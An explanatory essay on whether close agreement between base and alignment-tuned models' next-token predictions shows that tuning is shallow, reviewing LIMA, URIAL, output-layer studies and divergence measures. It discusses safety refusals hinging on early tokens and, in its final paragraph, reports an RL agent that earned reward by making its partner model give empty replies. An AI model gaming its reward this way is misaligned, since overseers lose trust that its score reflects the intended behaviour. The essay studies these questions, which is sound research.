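# Can near-identical token predictions show that alignment tuning is shallow?

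## What is compared, and four meanings of "shallow"

Alignment tuning is the training that turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. To find out what this training changes, researchers often give the same text to the model from before tuning and the model from after it, then compare which word each would write next.

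Suppose a user asks the tuned model for the capital of Australia and it replies, "Thank you for asking! The capital of Australia is Canberra." The untuned model would be very unlikely to open with "Thank". But given that word, it also predicts "you" next, and given the reply up to "Australia is", it also predicts "Canberra". The two models differ at perhaps two of the ten words, and those two make the reply polite without affecting the answer. The tuning therefore seems to have changed very little. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) draws this inference on a larger scale. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and its tuned version ranked the same word first at 77.7% of positions, which the paper presents as direct evidence that tuning mainly teaches a style.

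Whether near-identical token predictions show that alignment tuning is shallow depends on what "shallow" or "superficial" means. Researchers use these words for at least four different claims, and some of these can be true of a model while others are false.

### Tokens, base models and tuned models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes how the model predicts the next token from the tokens so far and repeats this to produce a reply. Each prediction, called the next-token distribution, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The vocabulary of *Ling-2.6-1T-base*, an open model from 2026, has 157,184 tokens. Software then picks a token from the distribution, either by always taking the most probable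 one (greedy decoding) or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling).

A base model has learned only to predict text, by training on a very large collection of documents. When given a question, it may answer, but as Lin and colleagues observe, it may also repeat the question, add more questions or supply background, since all of these are plausible ways for a document to continue.

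Developers turn a base model into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example requests with good answers and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score can come from a second model trained to predict human preferences, or from checking whether a maths answer is right. Direct preference optimisation, a related method that needs less compute, learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a scoring model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the published recipe of the open model Olmo 3, which uses 2.1 million supervised examples and then 150,000 preference pairs, before any reinforcement learning. Here, "tuned model" means the result of any combination of these stages.

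### Measuring the difference at one position

Suppose a language had only three tokens, and a base model and a tuned version of it have both just read "In the morning I drink". This text is the given prefix, and each model has to supply the next token. Here are the distributions for the base model and two imaginary tuned versions.

| Next token | Base model | Tuned version A | Tuned version B |
|---|---|---|---|
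| tea | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| coffee | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| water | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Top-rank agreement measures only whether both models give the highest probability to the same token. Version A agrees with the base model because both rank "tea" first, while Version B disagrees. Over a longer text, it is the share of positions at which the top-ranked tokens match.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens. For version A, the difference is largest for "tea", so the distance is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. Half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.35 + 0.34 + 0.01) / 2, gives the same number. For version B, the distance is 0.01.

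KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, with the tuned model's probabilities as weights:

$$D(\text{tuned} \,\|\, \text{base}) = \sum_x P_{\text{tuned}}(x) \ln \frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(x)}{P_{\text{base}}(x)}$$

For version A this is 0.80 ln(0.80/0.45) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.44) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.11), or 0.460 − 0.148 − 0.010, which is about 0.30 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). For version B it is about 0.0002. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping the base model and version A gives a different result, 0.40. It becomes large when the tuned model often uses a token to which the base model gives almost no probability.

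Top-rank agreement gets these two versions backwards. It counts version A as unchanged, although "coffee" has lost most of its probability, and version B as changed, although nobody could tell it from the base model without thousands of samples. The tea example is contrived. At many real positions, one token has nearly all the probability in both models, as "Canberra" does above, and the three measures lead to the same conclusion. But an agreement figure alone does not show how many of its positions are like this.

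KL divergence is also useful because it adds up along a text. If a tuned model writes 200-token responses and the divergence averages 0.01 nats per token, the divergence for the whole response is 2 nats. Its responses are then typically about seven times as probable under the tuned model as under the base model (e² ≈ 7.4), even though the difference at almost any single position would be hard to notice. Total variation distance can also apply to whole responses, where the event can be something a user cares about, such as "the response is a refusal".

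### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the idea of shallow tuning its best-known form and its name in *LIMA*. According to their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely from pretraining, and "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that if tuning is largely a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

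To test this, they tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 requests with answers, without any reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves, in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared the replies of the tuned model, LIMA, with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They rated LIMA's reply equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model that had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 example dialogues to the training data raised LIMA's share of excellent turns in conversation from 45.2% to 76.1%.

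These systems are long obsolete, but people still make the argument, which mistakenly infers the hypothesis from its corollary. A thousand examples might be enough because tuning merely selects a format, or because a little training can greatly change what a model does with its knowledge. Ratings of ordinary chat replies do not show which explanation is right. LIMA's own safety results suggest that the distinction matters, because the model learned an assistant's manner much more completely than it learned to refuse. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, with answers that declined in part or in full. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 where the user had malicious intent.

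An early forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, called the wording "a bit vague" and pointed out that nobody had defined "sufficiently" in the corollary, so a model that responds safely 80% of the time might count as sufficiently tuned. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes the complaint more systematically. It argues that the hypothesis's terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" lack precise definitions, and that this has hurt the debate on both sides. Supporters offer arguments with no obvious connection to each other: that a few examples can adapt a model, that changing a few parameters can, or that a well-chosen prompt can without any training. Critics supply their own definitions. Some take "the model already has the knowledge" to imply that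 performance should reach its ceiling after very little tuning, find that it does not, and conclude that the hypothesis is incomplete. The paper proposes program length as a common measure.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, accepts half of the hypothesis. It argues that tuning mostly draws out and amplifies behaviours latent in the base model, but that its effect is still "far from 'superficial'". For example, a second round of tuning raised the open model OLMoE's average evaluation score from 35 to 48, with most of the pretraining unchanged. On this view, where an ability comes from is a separate question from how much tuning changes behaviour, and I think most of the confusion about shallow tuning comes from conflating the two.

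### Four claims under one word

It helps to split "shallow" into claims that evidence could settle one at a time:

1. The style claim: tuning changes a model's manner and format, while its knowledge comes from pretraining.
2. The first-tokens claim: safety tuning changes little beyond the first few tokens of a response.
3. The small-change claim: a few examples, a few parameters, one direction in the model's internal activations or a short program can capture what tuning adds.
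4. The fragility claim: what tuning adds is easily undone, for instance by a little further training.

The first-tokens claim is the easiest to state mathematically. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) expresses it as a small upper bound on how much the base and tuned models' next-token distributions differ beyond some position in the response, given the same prefix. If the bound holds, the tuned model would keep the base model's ability to continue a sufficiently long harmful opening.

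Papers often present these claims together. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, introduces the superficial alignment hypothesis as a thesis about style, then cites as support both the concentration of changes in early tokens and an account of safety as a small reorientation of decision directions. The findings may well be related, but none of the claims entails the others, and it is easy to invent models for which some are true and others false.

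One of these claims can hold while another fails. If tuning made a model reverse its answer to every yes-or-no question and otherwise write exactly as before, a one-line program could describe the change, so the small-change claim would hold. The style claim would fail completely, because tuning would have reversed the substance of the answers without changing their manner. If tuning only added a safety warning to the end of each answer, the change would be purely stylistic, but the first-tokens claim would be false because the only change comes last. Fragility is independent too, since a behaviour that took two million examples to instil might disappear after a hundred contrary examples, and one instilled with a hundred examples might be hard to remove.

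Accuracy and preference can also rank real models in opposite orders. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tuned one copy of the base model Llama-3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 grade-school maths problems. On a maths test, the LIMA copy scored 14.7% and the maths copy 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same replies by preference, using the instructions from the LIMA paper, it chose the LIMA copy in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy in 0.24%. The judge evidently favoured a chatty style even where the maths was wrong, which is a reason to be careful with the 2023 preference results too.

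They also sorted the errors that their models made as the number of task-specific training examples grew. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. A very small dataset therefore captures the change in style but not the change in mathematical performance. Two more recent papers make a similar distinction. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), using a model with about one billion parameters, reports that minimal supervised tuning was enough to teach the form of an answer and that reasoning improved during reinforcement learning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what chat tuning adds is confined to a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but suggests that reasoning may be less superficial.

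None of this quite refutes the style claim, at least the half about where a model's knowledge comes from. Better reasoning after tuning might be a new skill or a latent one that tuning made reliable, and a test score does not show which.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what six open base models and their tuned versions represent internally with what they answer, and found another split. In one task, the models judged whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers separated them poorly, and tuning made this worse, lowering d′, a standard index of sensitivity, by 0.34 on average. In another task, judging whether negated statements are true, several base models answered wrongly even though probes could detect the truth almost perfectly, and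 tuning corrected those answers. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis as far as the representation of the text is concerned. They do not fit the view that tuning changes only the last stages of processing, and tuning could considerably improve or worsen a judgement.

Of these claims, token agreement bears most directly on the one about first tokens, because it shows where in a response two models diverge. The diverging tokens also give some evidence about style. Token agreement does not directly measure how many examples or parameters the change required, or how much further training would remove it.

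### Which pairs of models researchers can compare

A full comparison needs the complete next-token distribution from both the tuned and the untuned model at every position. Companies that sell online access to a model do not usually provide this. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returns the probability of each token written and of at most five leading candidates at that position. Five candidates are enough to measure top-rank agreement, but not to determine KL divergence or total variation distance. Even this is missing for newer models. Reasoning models do not support token probabilities, according to an error message quoted in a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*

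Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. The most useful families include a saved copy (checkpoint) from each stage of training, which lets researchers separate the effect of supervised tuning from that of later stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists a typical collection: OLMo 2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, two later OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion, and a few others with 7 to 13 billion. Much larger pairs exist, such as the trillion-parameter *Ling-2.6-1T-base* and either of its two tuned descendants, but running a model of that size typically takes several connected machines, and few research groups will run two of them for a token comparison.

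The term "base" has also become loose. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that developers typically introduce instruction data in the later phases of pretraining, so many base models have already been trained on examples of requests and answers. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, a checkpoint with about 398 billion parameters released for research, is an exception. It comes from before those phases and was trained without instruction data, and a more conventional base model from the same run is also available. Where no such early checkpoint exists, base and tuned models could agree closely partly because some of the tuning happened before the base checkpoint was saved.

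The strongest open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag on its general capability index at four months in the first months of 2026. In October, on its page *Open-weight models*, it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. Most of the experiments, however, use pairs of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because these take little compute to run and come with good records of their training. Results from them may carry over to the strongest models of 2026, but only the companies that own those models can check.

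## The 2023 comparison of Llama 2 before and after tuning

Lin and colleagues got the 77.7% figure for Llama 2 by having the tuned model write answers, then checking how highly the base model ranked each token in turn. They did this for 1,000 requests and three pairs of models, each with about 7 billion parameters. They also argue that tuning is shallow because an untuned base model can rival tuned models if its prompt contains three good examples.

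### The rank method

The method has four steps:

1. Give a request to the tuned model and let it write a full answer by greedy decoding, so that every token is its own first choice.
2. Pick a position in the answer. Give the base model the request and everything the tuned model wrote before that position.
3. List the base model's candidates for the next token in order of probability, and find the rank of the token that the tuned model chose.
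4. Repeat this for every position.

A position is "unshifted" if the token ranks first in the base model, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted" if it ranks lower. The share of unshifted positions is therefore the same as top-rank agreement.

| Base model | Tuned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 | Vicuna | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
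| Mistral | Mistral Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

All three tuned models had been through supervised fine-tuning, but only Llama 2 Chat had also been through reinforcement learning. The base model ranked 92.2% of Llama 2 Chat's tokens among its top three predictions.

In one published example of a marginal position, Llama 2 Chat was asked to name the creator of Superman and described Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster as "two American comic book artists and writers". Just before the word "artists", it gave "artists" a probability of 48% and "writers" 45%. After the same text, the base model gave "writers" 58% and "artists", its third choice, 13%. The total variation distance is about 0.35, the same as between the base model and version A in the tea example, and the KL divergence is about 0.44 nats. These are large differences for a single position, but "writers and artists" means the same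 as "artists and writers".

Ranks can also make a difference look smaller than it is. If the base model gives 99% to its first choice, its second choice has at most 1% but can still count as a marginal token, which Lin and colleagues describe as one that the base model is still likely to produce. The 92.2% may therefore include many tokens that the base model would almost never write.

The two models' predictions also become more similar as the answer goes on. Averaged over the 1,000 requests, the KL divergence falls, and the base model's probability for the chosen token rises close to 1 near the end. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning matters more for early tokens than for later ones. That may be right, but text generally becomes easier to predict as it gets longer, so two quite different models would also tend to converge, and these averages can't distinguish between the two explanations.

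### The words that changed

Most of the tokens that Lin and colleagues list as frequently shifted fit a change of manner. They include pleasantries such as "Hello", "Thank", "glad" and "Great" (as in "Great question"), words that introduce lists, such as "Here", and connectives, such as "Additionally". "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", usually leads to a closing reminder. The marker that ends a response is in the lists for all three pairs. This may partly be an artefact, because the base model's prompt encloses answers in code-style quotation marks, so the base model would predict a closing mark before the end marker.

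The same lists contain "cannot", "sorry", "apolog" (from "apologize"), "never", "avoid", "harmful" and "ethical". In the paper's summary, safety disclaimers are stylistic tokens, along with greetings and connectives. But according to its more detailed discussion, models learn words such as "sorry" and "Instead" to prevent harmful or inaccurate information, which makes these words more than a matter of style. The lists also include "Sure", and whether a reply to a dangerous request opens with "Sure" or "sorry" may determine whether the user gets instructions or a refusal. A decision-critical position is a place like this, where the choice of token largely determines what the whole response does.

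The finding that shifted tokens are mostly stylistic depends partly on how one classifies them. The lists support it if refusals count as style, but if refusals count as behavior, the lists show that tuning changed what the model does as well as how it writes. We can't use an average over positions to choose between these readings, because it gives "cannot" the same weight as a comma.

### What the base model borrows

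At every position after the first, the base model's input includes the tokens the tuned model has already generated. Those tokens reflect the tuned model's earlier choices, so the base model only has to continue from them.

When asked for a good twist for a murder mystery, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat replied that it could not suggest harmful or illegal activities, and proposed a scavenger hunt. The base model of the same size, prompted with three examples, offered ten twists. Lin and colleagues present this as a case of oversensitive tuning and do not give token ranks for it. But given the words "I cannot suggest or promote any harmful or", a base model can roughly predict what comes next. The two models would therefore probably agree on most of the words in the refusal, even though the base model would have been unlikely to begin it.

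Lin and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They find that base models behave very similarly to tuned ones "when given an appropriate context as a prefix", and that the words "Thank you for asking! The" are enough to get a fluent answer from an untuned model. This is evidence, as they argue, that the base model already has what it needs to answer, but it also means that part of the measured agreement comes from text the tuned model has already written.

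The same paper shows that the two models differ widely when the base model writes its own text. With the plain question-and-answer template used for the token comparison, ChatGPT rated the safety of replies to 200 malicious requests on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 2 Chat scored 5.00 and the base model 1.57. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of replies to 800 ordinary requests at 4.10 for Llama 2 Chat and 3.05 for the base model. The models still agree on 77.7% of first choices, but four-fifths of the requests were ordinary ones about things like daily life and science, so that figure mostly describes replies to requests that didn't call for a refusal. Later experiments measured the divergence on harmful requests separately.

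The borrowed text matters much less for facts. In the paper's main example, the user asks for the smallest breed of dog. "Chihuahua" and the key figures for its weight and length appear at unshifted positions. Nothing in "Thank you for asking! The" reveals the breed, so the base model must have been able to supply it. Only the first piece of the word tests this, because the remaining pieces follow from the spelling. But it is a fair test and good evidence for the half of the style claim that concerns knowledge.

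The set-up may also make the models look more different than they are. In the Superman example, Llama 2 Chat received its standard written instructions to be respectful and safe, avoid harmful or biased content, and explain why if a question made no sense, while the base model received none. Some shifted tokens, perhaps especially the cautious ones, may come from the instructions rather than the tuning. A cleaner comparison would give both models the same instructions and report ordinary and malicious requests separately.

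### Three examples in place of tuning

If tuning mainly selects a style, a good prompt should be able to do the same. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt for this, called URIAL. It opens with instructions to be helpful, well organised and safe, and with permission to decline some controversial topics. Three example questions with answers follow. The first is about types of renewable energy, and its answer is a numbered list. The second is about how a detective can obtain a confession without violating a suspect's rights. The third is about the best way to torture a friend who stole some money, and its answer is a refusal.

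The table gives some of the scores, from 1 to 5. The average also includes clarity, depth and engagement.

| Model and prompt | Helpful | Factual | Safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, plain template | 3.05 | 3.14 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, three plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama 2 7B, three retrieved examples | 3.98 | 4.00 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
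| Llama 2 7B Chat (tuned) | 4.10 | 4.26 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (tuned) | 4.36 | 4.29 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.65 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat (tuned) | 4.50 | 4.54 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, two of the three base models scored higher on average than their tuned versions, and the third came close. Human judges compared 100 pairs of replies for Mistral and for the 70B model. They called more than 70% of the pairs ties, and in the rest they preferred the URIAL reply about twice as often as the tuned model's.

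The average score for Llama 2 7B hides a difference between helpfulness and safety. In the test with retrieved examples, software searched about 800,000 request-and-answer pairs and put the three most similar to each new request into the prompt. This raised helpfulness almost to the level of the tuned model, but safety only from 1.57 to 2.17. The model answered like an assistant but still complied with most malicious requests. Safety rose sharply only with URIAL, which contains explicit safety rules and an example refusal. A prompt with eight examples, including another on safety, raised it to 4.97. The 70B base model reached 4.88 with the renewable energy example alone, so the written rules were apparently enough for that model.

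In these tests, the model behaved safely because it was told to, and an assistant's manner alone was not enough. It needed little instruction, which supports the claim that tuning makes only a small change, but this does not mean that safety is a matter of style.

URIAL also seems to compare less well with tuned models in later tests. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried it on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of ten. Only 8% of the original 1,000 requests had come from MT-Bench. In all nine pairs, the tuned model scored higher on average than the base model with URIAL. The gap was small for Llama 2 70B (7.11 with URIAL, 7.20 tuned) and the original Mistral 7B (6.67 and 6.85), both of which were in the 2023 study. It was much larger for Llama 3 70B (6.40 and 8.74) and GPT-4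 (6.50 and 8.99). The 2023 paper had suggested that tuning matters less when the base model is strong. These results suggest the opposite, although the newer models may also have been tuned better.

Much of the gap came from the second turn of the conversation, where GPT-4's base model scored 5.04 and the tuned GPT-4 scored 9.03. URIAL's examples have no second turn, and adding examples with one to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for its tuned version. When Zhao and colleagues used the same good examples for prompting and for fine-tuning, the two methods did about equally well on the first turn, but fine-tuning did clearly better on the second.

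They also found that part of URIAL's success came from decoding settings rather than its examples. The 2023 evaluation used greedy decoding and penalised repetition. Under similar settings, a newer Mistral 7B base model with no examples scored 6.61 on the first turn, against 7.00 with URIAL. Its score without examples depended heavily on temperature, which controls how often software picks less probable tokens, while the tuned model did well at every temperature they tried. Tuning had apparently made poor tokens further down the list less probable. Top-rank agreement cannot detect this change, and neither can quality scores obtained with greedy decoding.

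### Recovering a particular tuned answer

A prompt can draw good answers from a base model without reproducing the answers the tuned model would have given. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tried to reproduce those answers with Llama 2 and Mistral base models. Their prompts contained examples answered by the tuned model and hints about what the new answer should contain. With both, the base models' answers were as similar to the tuned model's answers as the tuned model's answers were to each other. The researchers argue that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say that the model has it. They conclude that tuning captures the useful part of what a base model can already do and does not extend it.

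Like the given prefix, the hints are a weakness because they did some of the deciding about what to include, which is a good part of answering an open question, for the base model. Without the hints, the difference was larger. On 434 short questions about controversial subjects, GPT-4 rated the depth of Llama 2's answers at 1.49 for the base model, 3.18 with URIAL and 4.48 for the tuned model. The study also used only questions with several valid answers and left out most coding, rewriting and summarising tasks, so it provides little evidence on whether prompts can recover skills at tasks with one right answer.

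The paper's other main finding fits the style claim less well than the paper's conclusion does. Lake and colleagues sampled five answers to each controversial question and sorted them by the position they took. The base model mostly answered "yes" or "no" and often changed sides between samples. The tuned model usually presented both sides and was consistent across samples. One tuned answer tended to cover what several base answers covered together, and most of what it left out was unhelpful. This requires no new knowledge, so it supports the view that pretraining supplies the content. But a balanced account is a different answer from a flat "yes", so it would be odd to describe the change as one of tone.

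### What a new output layer can capture

URIAL and the hints don't show how much of the tuning they reproduce. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by allowing changes only in certain parts of the model.

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, then multiplies this list by a matrix, the output layer, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. They kept the rest of the base model fixed and trained only an addition to this matrix. The aim was to bring the base model's next-token distributions as close as possible to those of the tuned model:

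$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t D\big(P_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x_t)\,\|\,\text{softmax}[(W + \Delta W)\,h(x_t)]\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the text before position $t$, $h(x_t)$ is the list of numbers the base model computes from that text, $W$ is its original output layer and $\Delta W$ is the addition. Softmax converts scores into probabilities. The altered model can choose different words, but its internal processing of the text is the same as the base model's. Chen and colleagues call any gain made this way superficial.

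The results for Llama 2 7B include two other cheap methods for comparison: tuning on the 1,000 LIMA examples and prompting with URIAL.

| Test | Base | LIMA | URIAL | New output layer | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 3.7% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Truthful, informative answers | 34% | 42% | 41% | 66% | 68% |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
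| Harm score (lower is better) | 3.84 | 4.63 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety and toxicity. On average across the 7B and 13B models, it recovered 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in maths.

The LIMA column is evidence against a simple version of the style claim. Tuning on the 1,000 examples had given earlier models an assistant's manner, but here it raised the harm score above the base model's, probably because a model that answers requests more readily also answers harmful ones more readily.

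The full recovery of safety is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues see it as a sign that safety tuning is mostly superficial, and in their sense of the word it is, because changing the last step of processing was enough. But the output layer of Llama 2 7B is large, with about 130 million entries, one for each pairing of a vocabulary token with one of the internal numbers. Changing it also had a large effect, lowering the harm score from 3.84 to the lowest value in the table. The altered model solved more maths problems than before, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. The base model's internal numbers must already have differed enough between harmful requests and maths problems for a new output layer to treat them differently. This supports the small-change claim for safety but has little bearing on the style claim.

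In 100 test responses, the new layer brought the divergence from the tuned model close to zero over roughly the first ten tokens, where it had been largest, but was less successful on later tokens. The early differences were therefore large but simple, and the smaller later ones were harder to reproduce. This complicates the idea that falling divergence shows that the later changes are unimportant.

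One of the maths problems asks for the total cost of some pastries. The tuned model and the altered base model both worked out the three amounts correctly as $204, $160 and $330. The tuned model then added them correctly to get $694, but the altered model got $894. At the first digit of the total in the tuned model's answer, the base model's first choice was 8 rather than 6. The rank method counts this as a single position late in a fairly long response, although it decides whether the answer is right.

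### The same method on reasoning training

The rank method is still in use. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, applied it to models trained to reason step by step. They rewrote programming competition tasks as everyday stories and trained models on them with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
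|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The fine-tuning figures are very close to those from 2023, but the "base" models in this study had already had instruction tuning, so the comparison covers only an extra round of training.

Reinforcement learning usually had a larger effect than fine-tuning on the reasoning tests, even though it changed fewer token predictions. This suggests that high agreement does not mean that little of importance has changed. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, solved 22% of a set of small mazes before training, 22% after fine-tuning and 40% after reinforcement learning. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 15.6% before training, 16.7% after fine-tuning and 28.3% after reinforcement learning.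 In a response of 1,300 tokens, 0.2% is two or three shifted tokens. Zhang and colleagues do not say which of their models the token figures describe, so one cannot match the figures exactly to these gains.

They also looked at which tokens shifted. After fine-tuning, the common ones included "requested", "allowed", "sequence" and "grid", which they attributed to the phrasing of the training data. After reinforcement learning, they included "count", "sum", "operation" and "determined", which they connected with calculation. This evidence is rather impressionistic, since "sequence" could also belong to a calculation. The training method better explains the high agreement. Reinforcement learning starts from text that the model already tends to write, and in this case it also included a small penalty for moving away from the original distribution. Such training should produce high agreement,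 whatever the model learns from it.

### How much of the style claim this supports

The claim that a model's knowledge comes from pretraining is well supported, at least for factual questions. Base models supplied facts that the given prefix did not contain, and with a good prompt they answered factual questions about as well as tuned models did. In one case in the 2023 paper, the tuned model did worse. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral Instruct said it had not, while the Mistral base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name, Meta. Lin and colleagues suggest that the tuned model had forgotten the fact, but it may have retained the fact and become less likely to produce it after tuning.

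On either explanation, tuning changed the content of an answer, which is a problem for the other half of the claim, that tuning changes only manner and format. That half describes greetings, lists and closing reminders well, and probably most of what users noticed about assistants in 2023. It fits refusals only if refusing counts as a manner, and even then the retrieved examples and LIMA show that a model can acquire the rest of the manner without the refusals. It fits maths only in part, because a more orderly layout helped Llama 2, but the model still added $204, $160 and $330 incorrectly.

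## An invented example: 99.7% agreement and opposite behaviour

Two models can rank the same token first at nearly every position and still respond to the same request in opposite ways. This is easiest to show with an invented pair, because we can choose their probabilities and calculate exactly how each would behave.

A user sends a harmful request to a base model and its tuned version, and each replies with 300 tokens. The first token is either "Sorry", after which both models always refuse, or "Sure", after which both always comply. The probability of "Sorry" is 0.05 for the base model and 0.99 for the tuned model. After the first token, the two models have identical next-token distributions when given the same text. Tuning has therefore changed the model's predictions only at the first token, which is also the only token that determines whether it refuses or complies.

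At that position, the base model ranks "Sure" first and the tuned model ranks "Sorry" first. They agree at the other 299 positions, so top-rank agreement is 299/300, or 99.7%. Lin and colleagues measured 77.7% for Llama 2, which would mean about 67 disagreements in a response of this length. Under their rank method, the one disagreement in the invented example would count as marginal, because "Sorry" is the base model's second choice, and no tokens would count as shifted.

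The KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model at the first position is

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.05} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.95} \approx 2.956 - 0.046 = 2.91 \text{ nats}$$

and it is zero everywhere else, so the mean over 300 tokens is about 0.0097 nats. Both figures suggest that the models are almost the same, but the base model refuses 5% of the time and the tuned model 99%. With greedy decoding, the base model always complies and the tuned model always refuses.

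### The total and the mean

The divergence for the whole response is also 2.91 nats, because KL divergence adds up along a text. The exact form of this is the chain rule. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over the responses that the tuned model writes gives

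$$D\big(P_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \text{tuned}}\Big[D\big(P_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over such texts sampled from the tuned model. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* that the texts must come from the model named first in the divergence, which here is the tuned model. To handle responses of different lengths, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, treat a finished response as repeating its end marker up to a fixed maximum length. The repeated markers add nothing to the sum.

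If the invented responses had 3,000 tokens instead of 300, the mean would fall to 0.00097 nats, while the total and the two refusal rates would stay the same. If the mean instead stays the same as responses get longer, the total grows. *VeriCache* (2026) shows this for a divergence that stays above some minimum at every step. So the same mean can correspond to a small change in short responses or a very large one in long responses.

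A simple formula also gives the divergence that a change in behaviour requires. Suppose the base model shows some behaviour in a fraction $q$ of its responses, and tuning keeps only those responses, in their original proportions. Each of them becomes $1/q$ times as probable, so the total divergence is $\ln(1/q)$. For a behaviour with a base rate of 5%, this is 3.0 nats, slightly more than in the invented example, because the tuned model there still complies 1% of the time. For a behaviour that the base model shows once in 22,000 responses, it is 10 nats, which is a mean of only 0.0033 nats per token over 3,000 tokens.

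Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, observed something like this in a real model. They trained an agent built on the Mixtral base model to play a teacher in a written conversation, with the unaltered base model as the student. The agent earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive, and its total divergence from the base model over a 256-token transcript could not exceed 10 or 20 nats. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to give empty replies. With the 10-nat limit, it learned to do the same with moderate success.

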